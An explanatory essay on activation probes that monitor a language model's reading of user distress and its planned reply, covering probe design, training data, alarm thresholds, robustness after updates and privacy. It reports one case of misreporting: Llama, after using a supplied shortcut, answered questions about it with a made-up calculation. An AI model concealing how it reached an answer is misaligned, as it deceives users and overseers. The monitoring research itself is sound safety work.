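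Reading only the last user token has a cost. In McKenzie and colleagues' tests, probes that read a single final token were consistently poor, while the best ones combined all the tokens. Their *attention probe* learns two vectors, q and v, and calculates

score = Σ w_j (v · x_j), with w_j proportional to exp(q · x_j)

where x_j is the activation at token j. The vector v measures how strongly each token indicates high stakes, and q determines how much that token counts. In very long inputs, even a weighted average can dilute a short passage that matters. Kramár and colleagues therefore chose a probe that calculates averages over windows of ten tokens and uses the highest. A distress monitor could use the same method to detect one sentence of despair in a long message about something else.

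The handoff token provides the earliest complete reading of the coming reply, but much of what it reveals may also be predictable from the text. Gao re-examined probes that use activations from before the reply to predict whether Llama-3.2-3B will refuse, and compared them with a text-based predictor that included forecasts from a larger language model. On requests not in the training data, the probe had an AUROC of 0.942 and the text-based predictor 0.907. With thresholds meant to keep false alarms below 5%, the probe caught 71% of refusals and the text-based predictor 62%. The activations improved the prediction, but most refusals were predictable without them.

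If the model reasons before it replies, a monitor should read the plan again when the reasoning ends and the reply begins, because the plan can change during the reasoning. A service that can hold back a reply until it is complete could check the text instead. Reading the plan is most useful when the user sees the reply as the model writes it, because even the opening words may do harm.

### Labels and training data

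Labels for a monitor of the user's state should come from evidence about the user, and labels for a monitor of the planned reply should come from replies that the monitored model wrote. Star and colleagues designed their distress probe to recover the model's representation of the user rather than to match human ratings. But a crisis monitor has to find people who need help, so its developers should test it against the judgement of clinicians or of the users themselves.

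According to *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (2026), language models write almost all the training data for such probes. Crossing is especially important for this data, because a model asked to write a conversation with a distressed user will usually make the assistant caring too. Developers can use system prompts to vary the monitored model's replies to the same messages. They should then report accuracy separately for each combination of user and reply, since the overall figure hides the 100 neglected users.

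Varying the user and the reply independently doesn't control for vocabulary. McKenzie and colleagues found that their probe rated a text about someone collecting a food delivery through "emergency exit doors" as high-stakes, but as low-stakes when they removed the word "emergency". This happened even though they had used a word-counting classifier to filter out training examples that depended too heavily on such words. Gao found that a text classifier did almost as well as an activation probe on McKenzie and colleagues' data (AUROC 0.940 versus 0.945). *False Sense of Security* (2025) found that probes for malicious requests had mainly learned trigger words and the phrasing of instructions. In one set of tests, controlling for these patterns reduced accuracy from over 99% to between 18% and 37%.

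One remedy is to add *hard negatives*, harmless examples that closely resemble harmful ones. Kramár and colleagues asked cybersecurity experts to collect questions such as how attackers carried out the 2017 Equifax breach. Their chosen probe wrongly flagged 6.7% of such questions in testing, compared with 14.1% for Gemini 2.5 Flash used as a classifier. For a distress monitor, hard negatives would include a nurse asking how to support a suicidal patient and a novelist asking for feedback on a sad scene.

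### When to run two probes

A user probe alone is enough if the service only wants to show a helpline to people in distress. An output monitor alone may be enough if a reply is harmful no matter who receives it, as with instructions for making a weapon. Two probes, one for the user and one for the planned response, are useful when the problem is a mismatch between them, such as when a distressed user is about to get an unconcerned reply.

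Suppose the service has one crossed probe for distress and another for a caring reply. Each is right 95% of the time for every combination of the two, and their errors are independent. The service raises an alarm when the first probe detects distress and the second does not detect a caring reply. This catches about 90 of the 100 neglected users (95% × 95%). It also flags about 4,500 other conversations, nearly all of them ordinary ones where the distress probe was wrong.

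Only about one alarm in 50 would be correct, so the service couldn't reasonably interrupt every flagged conversation. But it would flag 4.6% of conversations, a smaller share than Anthropic's probe passed to its second classifier. A language model could read each flagged message with its draft reply and judge whether the reply neglects the user.

The comparison works only if the probes measure different things. The faulty probe from the earlier example and its counterpart for a caring reply would nearly always agree, so comparing them would flag only about 10 of the 100 neglected users. Developers should test the pair on conversations where the reply doesn't suit the user before relying on it. Two probes that never disagree in use are a warning sign, because some users do get such replies.

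### Persona vectors and concept decoders

Persona vectors, which Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025, may indicate how a model is about to behave. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the method needs only a plain-language description of a character trait, such as sycophancy. It produces examples with and without the trait and computes a difference-of-means direction from them. Developers can use this direction to steer or monitor the model, and measuring it at the handoff token gives a reading before the model has written anything.

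A trait vector seems to measure the response plan, since the trait belongs to the Assistant, but the user's message could also affect the reading. A vector for hostility might respond to a hostile user even if the model is about to answer politely, much as Claude's emotion vectors don't distinguish who has the emotion. Developers could check by sending the same hostile message under system prompts that produce polite and rude replies. If the reading represents the plan, it should change with the reply.

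Transluce's *Predictive Concept Decoder* (December 2025) can answer questions about either the user or the model's upcoming behaviour. An encoder reduces the activation at each token to the 16 most active of 32,768 learned concepts. The decoder, which resembles Choi and colleagues', receives only these concepts and a question. The encoder doesn't receive the question, so its concepts have to be useful for many questions. Huang and colleagues first trained the encoder and decoder together on web text, using the concepts from 16 tokens to predict the next 16 tokens. They then trained the decoder to answer questions about what Llama-3.1-8B assumes about its users.

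This second stage left out questions about gender and age, but the decoder eventually answered them about as well as one that received the full activations. To test the decoder on behaviour, Huang and colleagues asked Llama for a large prime number and included the answer as a "top-secret shortcut". When they asked Llama afterwards whether it had used a shortcut, it tended to respond with a clever but made-up calculation. The decoder, using only activations from the user's message, was much better at revealing the shortcut, though a version that received the full activations did best.

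Passing this test doesn't show that the decoder detected what Llama was going to do. The user's message contained the shortcut and Llama used it, so a decoder that detected only the user's offer would also have passed. A second test has the same weakness. The decoder often named the dangerous activity that Llama was about to help with, but the test included only prompts that Llama did help with, so the decoder could have named the activity just by recognising the request. Both tests need cases in which the message stays the same but Llama behaves differently.

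Asking the decoder whether the user is distressed and whether the reply will be caring isn't equivalent to running two independent probes, because both answers come from the same concepts. The decoder is also a language model, so it may predict a caring reply to a distressed user simply because that is what usually happens. The decoder's advantage is that people can inspect the concepts behind an answer, though some of their descriptions are vague. For example, when the decoder attributed refusals to worries about legal liability, the supporting concept covered full stops, legal contexts and "references to future events".

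### From a score to an alarm

A monitor with a high AUROC can still miss many cases at the low false-alarm rate a service needs. Gao combined activations with text to detect high-stakes conversations and reached an AUROC of 0.957. At a threshold designed to keep false alarms below 5%, the combined monitor caught only 64% of the high-stakes cases.

False alarms also accumulate over a conversation. If a monitor checks n messages, each with a false-alarm rate p, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is

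1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With a false alarm rate of 1% per message, a calm user who sends ten messages has a 9.6% chance of triggering an alarm if errors are independent. For the 93,100 calm users in the worked example who get a plain reply, that would mean about 8,900 false alarms instead of 931. Errors within one conversation are probably related, so the real number would be lower, but a service should still measure false alarms per conversation.

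The threshold itself needs enough data. To be 95% confident that the false-alarm rate is below α, a service needs at least

m = log(0.05) / log(1 − α)

independent conversations that should not trigger an alarm. That is 59 conversations for a rate of 5%, 299 for 1% and about 6,000 for 0.05%. The guarantee applies only if later conversations resemble those in the sample. In one of Gao's tests, on an AI agent that used tools, thresholds meant to allow 10% false alarms produced 19% to 20% on new tasks.

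### Rechecking after an update

Developers often train a probe once and then continue to change the model. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, froze probes for two models and tested them after 12 kinds of update. Quantization, which stores the model's numbers less precisely to save memory, lowered the AUROC by 0.05 or more in only 1% to 3% of cases, depending on the method. Fine-tuning, which trains the model further on a smaller set of examples, did so in 43% to 54% of cases. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) also found that probes on prompt tokens tolerate changes in numerical precision, as well as changes in how many requests the model processes at once.

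Duan's probes for personal information in a prompt had large drops in performance in 57% of cases, compared with 36% for harmful requests, 21% for high stakes and 8% for "refusal-compliance". The labels for the refusal-compliance probe distinguished safe prompts from unsafe ones, whatever the model did, so it was another monitor of the request. Its stability therefore doesn't show that signals about the reply survive training well, and it may not be general either. On prompts from the same collection, *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) found that ordinary probes on Qwen2.5-3B lost 8 to 10 points of AUROC after further refusal training.

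The damage was usually repairable. New probes trained on the updated activations recovered most of the lost accuracy, so the information had mostly moved rather than disappeared. In a further test, Duan repaired all 111 probes that needed it by realigning the activations, without new labels.

User and reply probes need different checks after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning doesn't change whether the user who wrote a message was distressed, so developers can run the old messages through the new model and keep the labels. The model's replies may have changed, so developers have to generate and label new ones. They also have to repeat the crossed test, because an update that makes the model more caring will leave fewer distressed users with unconcerned replies. A user probe retrained on ordinary conversations will then depend even more on the reply.

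### Whether to read users' states at all

The best argument for monitoring distress is that some users need human help. In *A Conditional Companion* (2026), a study of people with mental health disorders who use chatbots, participants found the chatbots helpful for mild to moderate difficulties but considered human help indispensable in an acute crisis. A service can't offer that help if it doesn't notice the crisis. *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement* (2026) argues that language models could make early screening more widely available, especially where resources are limited. Screening with probes would take little extra compute, because probes reuse activations the model already computes.

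The model may also infer things about its users whether or not anyone checks. Those inferences can affect a reply without appearing in the model's explanation, as when users' identities changed Claude's confidence. Measuring them can help auditors detect if a model treats some users worse than others.

The privacy objection is that people don't expect a question about notice periods to produce a record of their mental health. McKenzie and colleagues warn that probes for users' vulnerabilities could make manipulation and surveillance easier. A company could use a distress score to offer a helpline, but also to judge when someone is likely to buy something or keep talking. Because a probe takes very little compute, the company could score every user in every conversation.

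Gao points out that a frozen model's activations are completely determined by its input, so in principle anyone with the full input could make the same predictions as a probe. A probe therefore doesn't read the user's mind or give the company access to anything beyond the text. Privacy is still a concern, because someone who mentions poor sleep and a recent dismissal hasn't chosen to disclose depression, even if a model can infer it.

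False alarms can also do harm. In the worked example, 62% of the alarms concern people who aren't distressed. Showing such a user an unnecessary helpline number does little harm, but putting a note on their account or calling the police could harm them seriously. If the probe has learned stereotypes, false alarms will also affect some groups more than others.

The case for monitoring is strongest when the company tells users about it, uses the score only to offer help within the conversation, and doesn't keep the score. It is much weaker for advertising, insurance or employment, where users gain little from an accurate inference and may be harmed whether the inference is right or wrong. A company that only wants to stop bad replies should first consider whether checking the reply against the message would be enough, since that wouldn't require a separate score for the user's state of mind.
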